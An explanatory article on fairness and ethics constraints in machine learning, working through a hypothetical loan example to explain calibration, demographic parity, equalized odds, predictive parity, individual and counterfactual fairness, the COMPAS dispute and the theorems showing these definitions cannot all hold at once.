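# Fairness and Ethics Constraints on Machine Learning and Their Effect on Model Outputs

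## What does a learned model output, and what is a constraint on it?

Fairness and ethics constraints on machine learning are limits that developers, regulators, courts or legislators place on what a model may output. These models learn their behaviour from data. To decide who gets a loan, for example, a programmer runs a procedure that extracts a rule from records of past loans, instead of writing the rule by hand. Those records come from a society in which groups differ in income, health and how the authorities treat them, so the rule often produces different results for different groups, and people object to that on moral and legal grounds. Such objections are old in American lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbade creditors to discriminate by sex or marital status, and amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin and age. Chatbots and image generators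 have since led to another kind of limit, on which texts and pictures a system may produce at all.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the phrase "algorithmic fairness" has no special moral meaning, and those who use it are arguing about ordinary fairness, which is itself contested. Whichever notion of fairness it is based on, a constraint replaces some of the outputs a model would otherwise have produced. To judge the replacements, one has to know what the original outputs were.

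### Why the output is usually a probability

Most of the models in this debate come from supervised learning. The developer collects past cases, each a pair of features x (income, past debts) and a recorded outcome y (repaid or not), and picks a loss function, which puts a number on how bad a given answer is when the truth turns out to be y. Training is then a search through a large family of functions f for the one with the lowest average loss on the N past cases:

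average loss of f = (1/N) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(x_N), y_N)]

This average is only an estimate of the expected loss on future cases, which is what the developer cares about (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).

Now suppose that 80% of past borrowers with a certain record repaid, and write repayment as 1 and default as 0. The function has to return one number for all of them, because their features are identical. If the loss is the squared distance between the number and the outcome, an answer of 1 costs 0.2 on average, since it is off by one for a fifth of the borrowers. An answer of 0.5 costs 0.25. An answer of 0.8 costs 0.16, and no other number does as well. In general, where a share p of the borrowers repays, the answer a has an average cost of

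(a − p)² + p(1 − p)

and the second term is there whatever the answer is. The best anyone can do is set a = p and get rid of the first. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the general proof. They also show that the other common choice, log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened), leads to the same place: the lowest expected loss comes from stating the probability itself.

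A well-trained model returns, for each combination of features, roughly the share of such cases that had the outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, compare the ideal version to a "statistical lookup table" and warn against reading an entry in the table as an individual's own probability. If a court's software gives a defendant a reoffending score of 0.7, the score may be accurate because seven in ten people with that score reoffend, even if this defendant never does.

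For predictions about human lives, more features and better algorithms have mostly not moved the shares towards 0 or 1. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, used a survey of children born in large American cities around 1999. They built more than 15,000 features from the first nine years of each child's life and trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes at age 15. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones, the models typically did little better than a very simple benchmark. The sample was only 2,121 families, so we can't tell from this result whether the lives were unpredictable or the data too limited.

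Lack of data explains much less of the error in predicting Dutch births. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years, some of them using government records on about 4 million people as training data. The best model trained on those records identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it identified had one. A fine-tuned large language model did slightly worse than the winning method, an ensemble of decision trees, and more data hardly helped beyond about 100,000 training cases. The organisers also simulated a population in which people of the same age, partnership status and intentions differed only by luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception. In the simulation, luck alone limited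 predictions from the records to an F1 score between 0.88 and 0.96, where F1 combines the two percentages above and 1 is perfect. The best real model scored 0.59. Some of the shortfall is therefore biological chance, but most of it must come from missing information, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance.

Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, is what remains however much anyone learns from the available features. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data or a better model would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might assign a probability of 0.5 in both cases, even though a dictionary would answer the question about the word and nothing could settle the toss in advance. Similarly, a lender cannot tell from a score of 0.6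 whether it is based on ten thousand similar borrowers or on five.

The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also moves when the features change. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, notes that aleatoric uncertainty counts as irreducible only until somebody measures something new. In the Dutch contest, a separate survey had asked people whether they intended to have a child, which the government records may well not reveal. The best survey model had smaller errors than the best records model on the same test people, despite training on about a thousand cases rather than millions. When the organisers retrained two survey models without the question on intentions, performance dropped substantially. Some of what looked like chance in the records was therefore due to information they lacked. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that two terms are too few, since researchers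 have attached several different mathematical quantities to each. They have a point, but the distinction is clear enough to work with when the outcome and the list of features are fixed.

### From a score to a decision

The model gives each loan applicant a score, here an estimated chance of repaying, such as 0.6. The lender has to either approve or deny the loan, so it sets a cutoff and approves everyone whose score is above it. Suppose a thousand people in group A and a thousand in group B apply for a loan, and the model gives each of them one of four scores.

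| Score | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Decision at a cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 400 | refuse |
| 0.4 | 200 | 300 | refuse |
| 0.6 | 300 | 200 | approve |
| 0.8 | 400 | 100 | approve |
| **Approved** | **700** | **300** | |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, which means that in each group 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 repay, and the other three scores match their repayment rates in the same way. A group's base rate is the share of its people who would repay. Adding up the rows gives 20 + 80 + 180 + 320 = 600 people in A, or 60%, and 80 + 120 + 120 + 80 = 400 people in B, or 40%. Although the scores contain no mistakes, nobody can tell which 60 of every 100 people with a score of 0.6 will repay.

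The best cutoff is 0.5 if both kinds of error are equally bad. Approving an applicant with score p is wrong with probability 1 − p (the person defaults), and refusing is wrong with probability p (the person would have repaid), so approval is the better choice exactly when p is above 0.5. With this cutoff, the lender makes 600 wrong decisions out of 2,000. If the lender also approves the 500 people at 0.4, the total rises to 700, because 300 of them default, while refusing them would have been wrong only 200 times. Refusing the 500 people at 0.6 also raises the total to 700.

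*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general rule, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost given the probability. Unequal costs move the cutoff, sometimes a long way. Barocas and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good one earns. The cutoff then rises to 6/7, about 0.86, and a lender with those costs would approve nobody in the table. Assuming equal costs is a simplification, and not an especially realistic one for banks, but it helps separate the scores, which come from the data, from the cutoff, which depends on what the lender stands to lose. Arguments about "the algorithm" tend to confuse the two.

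Deciding what counts as "repaid" is a third human choice, made before the others. In the Federal Reserve data that Barocas and colleagues analyse, one way to be classed as a bad performer is to fall 90 days behind on a single account. A model trained on such data predicts that classification, which is close to what a lender wants to know but isn't quite the same.

### The general form of a constraint

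With one cutoff for everybody and scores that mean the same thing in both groups, the lender approves 70% of A and 30% of B. Some definitions of fairness condemn that gap and others have no quarrel with it. Suppose somebody with authority over the lender wants it smaller. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, write the usual form of such a demand, which in simplified notation is

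minimise L(f) subject to U(f) ≤ r

where L is the average loss, U is some measure of unfairness and r is the most unfairness allowed. Take U to be the gap in approval rates, which starts at 0.4. Any r of 0.4 or more then leaves the lender's decisions as they were. An r of 0.1 forces changes, and an r of 0 requires equal rates. The search is the same as before, over a smaller set of functions, so the lowest loss it can find is the same or higher, never lower. The formula is silent on what U should be, and most of the moral disagreement is about that.

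Developers often use a second form, which adds the unfairness to the loss at a price λ:

minimise L(f) + λ × U(f)

Panero and colleagues treat the constraint and the penalty as equivalent, with each r having its own λ. This is roughly right, but the loan example shows an exception. Let L be the expected number of wrong decisions and let U be the gap counted in people, which starts at 400. If the lender may look at group membership, it can shrink the gap by one person with the fewest added errors by approving somebody in B at 0.4 or refusing somebody in A at 0.6. Either move replaces a 0.4 chance of error with a 0.6 chance, so it adds 0.2 wrong decisions on average. Minimizing L + λU therefore leaves the gap at 400 if λ is below 0.2 and closes it completely if λ is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, every gap from 0 to 400 gives the same total. A regulator who would accept a gap of 100 people can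 set r = 100, but no λ singles out that gap.

Penalties can be even less reliable for neural networks. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, prove that the right λ recovers the constrained solution when the problem is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in), but that there may be no right λ otherwise. In their small counterexample, every λ either breaks the limit or goes further than the limit requires and needlessly sacrifices performance. An outsider can check a stated r, but they worry that a developer can relax a requirement by lowering λ and pass the change off as routine tuning. They accept penalties when fairness is one preference among several, but object to them for requirements that are supposed to be non-negotiable. They also concede that even a proper constraint may hold on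 the training data and fail on new people.

A developer can impose the limit by altering the records before training, by solving one of the two problems above during training, or by adjusting the finished outputs, for example by giving each group its own cutoff. The first two methods generally change the scores in the loan table, while the third can leave every score as it is and change only who gets a loan.

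### Language models

A language model also outputs probabilities, but over a much larger set of possibilities. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines it as a probability distribution over texts, conditional on the user's query. Every possible continuation has some probability, and the answer the user sees is one draw from that distribution. There is no cutoff, and the same question can get different answers. Before any further training, the probabilities reflect how similar texts tend to continue, not whether the statements in them are true.

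An ethical limit is a rule or training signal that makes some of these outputs less likely, or bars them, on moral grounds. The usual method starts with a reward model, a second model that scores how desirable each answer is. The developer then looks for the distribution with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for straying from the original model. This has the same form as the fairness problem but with the roles reversed, because the developer maximises the moral aim (or an imperfect stand-in for it) and uses the penalty to preserve faithfulness to the data. The solution, which *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes as an exponential tilt, multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A developer can get a similar effect without retraining by drawing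 several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) notes that this also amounts to sampling from a new distribution.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores the first low enough that its factor is a fifth of the others'. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.17, 0.5 and 0.33. Banning the first answer gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. In both cases, the second answer remains 1.5 times as likely as the third, and these two answers gain the probability that the first lost, regardless of their quality.

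## What do the formal definitions of fairness require of the outputs?

The general form of a constraint does not specify U, the measure of unfairness, and researchers have proposed many candidates. The philosopher Brian Hedden alone lists eleven statistical measures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though several are closely related. In the definitions below, G is a person's group, X is the other features, S is the score, D is the decision (1 for approval) and Y is the outcome (1 for repayment). P(D = 1 | G = A), where the condition follows the bar, is the share of people in group A whom the lender approves.

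### Withholding the group

The simplest definition is blinding, which excludes G from the model's inputs so that the decision depends only on the other features, D = f(X). An auditor can check this from the list of inputs alone, without knowing anyone's group or waiting for outcomes. Under blinding, two people who match on every other feature must get the same output. We can't tell from the loan table whether the lender complies, because the cutoff doesn't depend on G but the model that produces the scores might.

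Even when a model is blinded to a person's group, other features often reveal it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject blinding because of these "redundant encodings". Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting his own answer would have hidden very little.

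Blinding a model to race or gender can create a disparity. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hypothetical car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of one race prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sees only the colour of the car overcharges them. If it also knows the driver's race, it can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race, and the remainder is a better sign of aggression. Castro's *Just Machines* makes a similar point about courts. In some places women reoffend less often than men, so a score that ignores gender overestimates the risk that women pose.

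### Comparing the decisions about two groups

Most of the other definitions compare rates between groups, and the loan example has all the numbers needed to calculate those rates. At the 0.5 cutoff, the lender approves 700 people in A, of whom 500 repay, and refuses 300, of whom 100 would have repaid. In B, it approves 300 people, of whom 200 repay, and refuses 700, of whom 200 would have repaid.

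| Rate at a cutoff of 0.5 | Group A | Group B | Definition that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of everyone | 70% | 30% | Demographic parity |
| Approved, out of those who would repay (true positive rate) | 83.3% | 50% | Equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| Approved, out of those who would default (false positive rate) | 50% | 16.7% | Equalized odds |
| Repaid, out of those approved | 71.4% | 66.7% | Predictive parity |
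| Correct decisions, out of all decisions | 70% | 70% | Equal accuracy |

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the same approval rate in each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Anyone who knows the decisions and each applicant's group can check this as soon as the decisions are made, before the loans fall due. The lender fails this test and also a looser version that Hardt and colleagues describe, modelled on the "80% rule" in American discrimination law, which requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher. The lender's lower rate is 43% of its higher rate.

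Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for two reasons. First, a lender who knew exactly who would repay would violate it, because they would approve 60% of A and 40% of B. Second, it permits decisions that look plainly unfair. A lender could satisfy it by approving the 500 people in A with the highest scores and 500 people in B at random. Something like this can happen without malice when a lender has little data on B. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which someone picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against the group later.

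Hardt and colleagues' own proposal, equalized odds, compares only people with the same outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Equal opportunity is the top line alone. A lender with perfect foresight always passes both, because it approves every repayer and no defaulter in either group. The lender in the example fails both. Someone in B who would repay has a 50% chance of a loan, against 83.3% for a similar person in A. People in A who would default are three times as likely to get a loan as their counterparts in B. (For a lender, a false positive is a loan that goes bad. In a court's risk score, "positive" usually means high risk, so a false positive is a person whom the court wrongly treats as dangerous.)

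Checking equalized odds requires the decision, group and outcome for every applicant, including those the lender refused. This is hard in practice because a real lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The example avoids this problem only because its scores are correct by assumption.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) apply the same idea to scores, before anyone picks a cutoff. Their "balance for the positive class" requires that people who would repay have the same average score in each group, and "balance for the negative class" requires the same for people who would default. In the example, repayers average 0.67 in A and 0.5 in B, and defaulters average 0.5 in A and 0.33 in B, so repayers in B have the same average score as defaulters in A.

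Predictive parity reverses the condition. It starts from the people whom the lender approved and compares how many of them repay:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

To check predictive parity, the lender needs outcomes only for the loans it made, so it will eventually have the data. The lender narrowly fails, because 71.4% of approved applicants in A repay, compared with 66.7% in B, although each score means the same thing in both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that this can happen when the approved people in each group have different mixes of scores. Here, 400 of the 700 people approved in A have a score of 0.8, compared with 100 of the 300 in B. With a cutoff of 0.7, the lender would approve only people with a score of 0.8. It would then pass, because 80% of approved applicants in each group would repay, but it would approve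 40% of A and 10% of B. Predictive parity forbids riskier approvals in one group than in the other, but it doesn't set a minimum number of approvals.

The lender does pass a test of equal accuracy, with 70% of its decisions right in each group. Castro uses "classification parity" for this and any other requirement that predictive performance be equal across groups. But the mix of errors can differ between groups with equal accuracy. The lender makes 200 bad loans and wrongly refuses 100 people in A, while in B it makes 100 bad loans and wrongly refuses 200 people.

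### Requirements on the scores

Calibration within groups applies to the scores rather than the decisions. For every score s and every group g,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

The loan example satisfies calibration by construction, whatever the cutoff. The lender therefore passes one well-known test of fairness but fails several others, and with these base rates no adjustment would let it pass all of them. Checking calibration requires each person's score, group and outcome, with enough people at each score to measure a rate. Chouldechova uses a slightly weaker version, in which groups must have the same repayment rate at a given score, but that rate need not equal the score.

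Under calibration, a score of 0.6 can't mean a 60% chance of repayment in A and a 50% chance in B. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if it did, a decision-maker would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. But calibrated scores don't have to distinguish between people in the same group. Suppose the lender gives everyone in A a score of 0.6 and everyone in B a score of 0.4. These scores are calibrated because each equals the group's base rate. With a cutoff of 0.5, the lender approves everyone in A and rejects everyone in B, including the 400 who would have repaid.

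Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, worry about exactly this. A lender that expects little profit from a poor community may not bother to tell its members apart. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration on a whole collection C of sets of people at once. Let p be a person's true chance of repaying, given everything in the data. A model is α-calibrated on a set if

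|v − average p of the people in the set with score v| ≤ α

for every score v, after leaving out at most a fraction α of the set. It is α-multicalibrated on C if it is α-calibrated on every set in C.

The collection can include every sufficiently large set that a simple computation can identify, such as all combinations of four attributes. The sets may overlap and don't have to be defined by race or sex. Suppose 100 of the 300 people in B with a score of 0.4 have always paid their rent on time, and 80 of them would repay a loan, while only 40 of the other 200 would. The score of 0.4 is right on average (120 out of 300), so it satisfies ordinary calibration, but it violates multicalibration if the rent records are in the data and C includes sets based on them.

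To find a multicalibrated model, the algorithm starts with a guess for everybody. It then looks for a set and a score where the average outcome does not match the prediction, shifts the predictions for those people, and repeats until it finds no more. The number of past cases it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, but the search can take time proportional to the number of sets. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee means little if the data contain few loans to B, or no attribute that separates good risks from bad ones, and that it does not protect against records that are themselves unfair.

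### Comparing individuals

Demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration depend on at most three columns of data: the output, the group and the outcome. Hardt and colleagues prove that these columns can't always settle whether a lender discriminates. They describe one lender whose best score adds points for something like the language an applicant speaks at home, which helps predict repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. Another lender's best score is wealth, which differs between groups but directly affects the chance of repayment. Using home language looks like profiling, while using wealth doesn't, or at least not obviously. Yet the three columns can be identical for both lenders, so any test based on them must pass both or fail both, and telling the lenders apart requires considering what the features mean.

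Dwork and colleagues do this with a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, which is small if the two are similar for the purpose at hand. The model M gives each person a lottery over decisions. Individual fairness then requires

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

where D here is a distance between the two lotteries. For a loan it can be the difference in the chance of approval, so two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may have approval chances of 70% and 74%, but not 70% and 80%. No group appears in the condition. To check it, one needs the distance for every pair of people.

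In the loan example, a natural choice of d is the difference between two people's chances of repaying. This rules out a sharp cutoff, because applicants at 0.4 and 0.6 are only 0.2 apart while their chances of approval are 0 and 1. The lender could comply by approving each applicant with a probability equal to the score. It would then expect to make 800 wrong decisions instead of 600, and no other rule that respects this distance does better. On average, it would approve 60% of A and 40% of B, and this 20-point gap is the largest the condition allows here. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for distances of at most 1, the largest allowed gap equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move the people in one group to match the mix in the other.

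The constraint on the outputs depends on the distance d, so it matters a great deal who chooses it. Dwork and colleagues want d to reflect who is truly similar, or society's best current approximation of that. They expect it to be public, open to revision, and either imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. They concede that justifying the assumption that such a distance is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They also allow d to be adjusted deliberately, which they compare to how some admissions offices add points to disadvantaged students' test scores.

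Later work hasn't removed the difficulty. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) points to a proposal to bring in a human arbiter. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) shows that a learner who sees only a sample of pairs can't guarantee the condition for all of them, and it uses a weaker condition instead. Individual fairness is a good way to write down a judgement about who resembles whom, but somebody still has to make that judgement, and most of the original disagreement was about how to make it.

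### Comparing a person with a counterfactual self

Kusner and colleagues compare each applicant with the same applicant in a world where she belonged to the other group. A decision about someone in B with features x is counterfactually fair if

P(D(G←B) = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(D(G←A) = 1 | X = x, G = B)

where D(G←A) is the decision she would have received if her group had been A. Her other features don't stay fixed. Whatever her group caused changes along with it.

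Suppose that belonging to group A adds $10,000 to a person's income and that the rest of the income, U, doesn't depend on the group. An applicant in group B who earns $30,000 therefore has a U of $30,000. Changing her group to A while keeping U fixed raises her income to $40,000. A lender that requires $35,000 refuses her but would approve her if she were in A, so its rule is not counterfactually fair, even though it doesn't use group membership. A rule based only on U would give her the same result in either group. Kusner and colleagues show that any decision is counterfactually fair if it uses only factors that group membership doesn't affect.

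Taken literally, counterfactual fairness can forbid a perfect prediction. If prejudiced employers turn down people in group B, who then lose income and default, group membership is one of the causes of default. A lender that predicted every default correctly would then violate counterfactual fairness but satisfy equalized odds.

The loan table contains no causes, so it can't show whether the lender passes. The test needs a causal model, with equations for how the group and the hidden factors produce each feature. Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption:

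1. Use only observed features that the group doesn't affect. This assumes the least, but often there are few such features or none.
2. Assume hidden factors that influence the observed features with some randomness, and estimate them.
3. Assume equations that determine each feature exactly, and use the part of the feature that the group doesn't explain.

The counterfactual definition of fairness relies on causal assumptions that are generally unfalsifiable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that nobody can apply the definition directly when demographic records are incomplete, and the same is true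 of the group definitions.

Kusner and colleagues tested their method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. They thought that race and sex affected both the entrance exam and earlier grades, so they had no features to use at level 1. At level 2, they assumed a hidden quantity called "knowledge", independent of race and sex, and predicted grades from an estimate of it. The root-mean-square error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every feature and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. That last model's predictions still changed when they changed the race of simulated students. They simulated the students using their assumed causal model, so this result depends on the model's assumptions and can't confirm them.

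Researchers also dispute whether counterfactual fairness is distinct from demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) take opposite sides. If a decision depends only on things that are independent of the group, approval rates will be the same in both groups, which is demographic parity. But a lender can also reach equal rates by approving people in B at random, so equal rates alone don't show that anyone's decision would stay the same if their group changed.

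### The moral ideas behind the definitions

Most defenders of these definitions appeal to the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, but they disagree about what makes two cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the principle supports both equalized odds and predictive parity. The argument for blinding is that group membership is irrelevant to the decision, so decision-makers should not see it.

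Demographic parity suits people who care about how a society distributes opportunities. Chouldechova thinks it fits hiring and admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required, but finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Dwork and colleagues mention another argument for it, familiar from affirmative action, that measured qualifications miss the potential of people who never had the resources to develop it.

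Equal opportunity rests on desert, the idea that people who would repay a loan deserve the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds extends this to people who would default, on the view that people who behave alike should be treated alike. Hardt and colleagues also like that it shifts the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. Some philosophers appeal instead to equal care. Babic and Johnson King, whom the encyclopedia discusses, compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. The ratio is 2 to 1 in group A and 1 to 2 in group B, and they would take such a difference as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

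Predictive parity and calibration rest on the idea that an output should be equally good evidence about everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues write that calibrated scores "mean what they claim to mean". Hedden holds that using a score with different evidential weight in two groups means treating people differently because of their group. Multicalibration also requires diligence, since a creditworthy person in a poor community shouldn't lose a loan because the lender saw no profit in looking closely.

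*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) traces individual fairness to Aristotle's "justice as consistency". Counterfactual fairness comes from the idea that nobody should do worse because of their group, even if the disadvantage arose earlier, in their job or income. On that view, if someone defaults because a prejudiced employer wouldn't hire them, the lender shouldn't hold the default against them.

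## Why can one model not satisfy all the definitions?

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed records from Broward County, Florida, and reported that COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was biased against Black people. Its maker, Northpointe, used the same records to dispute this.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains where the numbers came from. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept those the county had scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted any score above 4 as higher risk. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They had two years of follow-up for 7,214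 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, out of those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled higher risk, out of those who reoffended (true positive rate) | 72% | 52% |
| Reoffended, out of those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk label, while white reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders not to have one. Northpointe relied on the bottom row. The *Response to ProPublica* from equivant, which now sells Northpointe's products, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias and appeals to predictive parity, since the label was about equally reliable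 for both groups.

Chouldechova checked both arguments on the same data and found that each side had described its rates roughly correctly. COMPAS is roughly calibrated and satisfies predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 and above, but its error rates differ between the groups across the range of cutoffs. The gap remained when ProPublica used a higher cutoff, as some critics thought it should. With only scores of 8 to 10 counted as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labeled high risk.

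ProPublica and Northpointe also argued about the samples. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends them, but Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported an important mistake in how the reporters had built their two-year datasets. Better data would change the percentages, but the conflict between the definitions follows from arithmetic and would remain unless the corrected base rates were equal.

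### How the base rate ties the other rates together

Take any group with base rate p, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of positive decisions that turn out right, which is what predictive parity equalizes. True positives make up a share p × TPR of the group, where TPR is the true positive rate. False positives make up a share (1 − p) × FPR. Among the positive decisions, the ratio of wrong ones to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

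[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In the loan example, A has a base rate of 0.6, a PPV of 0.714 and a TPR of 0.833, so the identity gives a false positive rate of 1.5 × 0.4 × 0.833 = 50%. B has a base rate of 0.4, a PPV of 0.667 and a TPR of 0.5, so its false positive rate is 0.667 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 16.7%. Both rates match the earlier count.

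Suppose a better model gives the lender a PPV of 70% and a TPR of 70% in both groups. The last two factors are then the same for A and B, but p/(1 − p) is still 1.5 for A and 0.667 for B, so the false positive rates must be 45% for A and 20% for B. The lender can make them equal only by letting PPV or TPR differ between the groups. This holds whether a neural network, a points system or a bank manager makes the decisions, because the derivation uses only counts of people.

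Smola and Smola (2026) note in *The Pokémon Theorem* that the conflict disappears in two small exceptions, when a decision has no true positives or no false positives. For example, a lender would satisfy all three requirements if it approved only people who are certain to repay and approved the same share of each group's repayers, even if it missed many others.

The identity also gives a rough idea of how much of the COMPAS disparity was unavoidable under Northpointe's preferred definition. Across all defendants in ProPublica's data, PPV was 61% and TPR was 63%. If both groups had those values, the false positive rate would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 points compared with the 21 ProPublica found. The actual gap is wider mainly because COMPAS labelled a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders as higher risk. So Northpointe could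 fairly say that predictive parity made unequal error rates inevitable, but not that it made these particular rates inevitable.

### Why calibrated scores can't also be balanced

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a lender can't avoid the problem by reporting scores without a cutoff. They require the scores to be calibrated within groups and to meet their two balance conditions.

Let x be the average score of people who would default and y the average score of people who would repay. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration fixes the total. If 100 people have a score of 0.6, their scores add up to 60, and 60 of them repay. Adding up over all the scores, the total score in a group equals its number of repayers, so the average score equals the base rate:

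py + (1 − p)x = p

which rearranges to

p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x

The total amount by which repayers' scores fall short of 1 must equal the total of the defaulters' scores. If p is the share of a group who repay, y is the repayers' average score and x is the defaulters' average score, then p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. If y is less than 1, dividing gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). This is impossible because the left side is the same for both groups, while the right side differs with their base rates. So y must be 1, which makes x 0. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, every repayer must have a score of exactly 1 and every defaulter a score of exactly 0, which is perfect prediction.

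The only other exception is when the groups have equal base rates. A lender could then satisfy all three conditions by giving every applicant the shared base rate as a score, but that score would be useless for choosing between applicants.

In the loan example, x is 0.5 and y is 0.667 in group A, while x is 0.333 and y is 0.5 in group B. Both sides of the equation equal 0.2 in each group, as calibration requires, but the averages have to differ between the groups for this to hold.

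Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the result is not specific to race or courts. Suppose more women than men carry some disease. Any test that estimates a person's risk must then be systematically skewed for at least one sex, give healthy people of one sex a higher average risk than healthy people of the other, or give carriers of one sex a higher average risk than carriers of the other.

Demographic parity conflicts with both calibration and equalized odds when base rates differ. If parity requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores, their average scores must be equal, but calibration requires each group's average score to equal its own base rate. A group's approval rate is FPR + p(TPR − FPR), where p is its base rate. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same TPR and FPR, so their approval rates can match only when TPR = FPR, which makes the decision no better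 than chance. Smola and Smola prove that, for scores, any two of these three families of definitions conflict when base rates differ, except in degenerate cases. They also note that researchers on educational and employment tests had found such incompatibilities by the 1970s.

### What the theorems leave possible

Calibration is a condition on scores and equalized odds is a condition on decisions, so a lender can satisfy both. Suppose that in A it approves only the 400 people with a score of 0.8. In B, it approves everyone at 0.8 and 0.6, plus a randomly chosen one in nine of the people at 0.4. On average, the true positive rate is then 53.3% in each group and the false positive rate is 20% in each group. The scores don't change, so they are as calibrated as before. However, the decisions violate predictive parity, because 80% of approved applicants repay in A and 64% in B.

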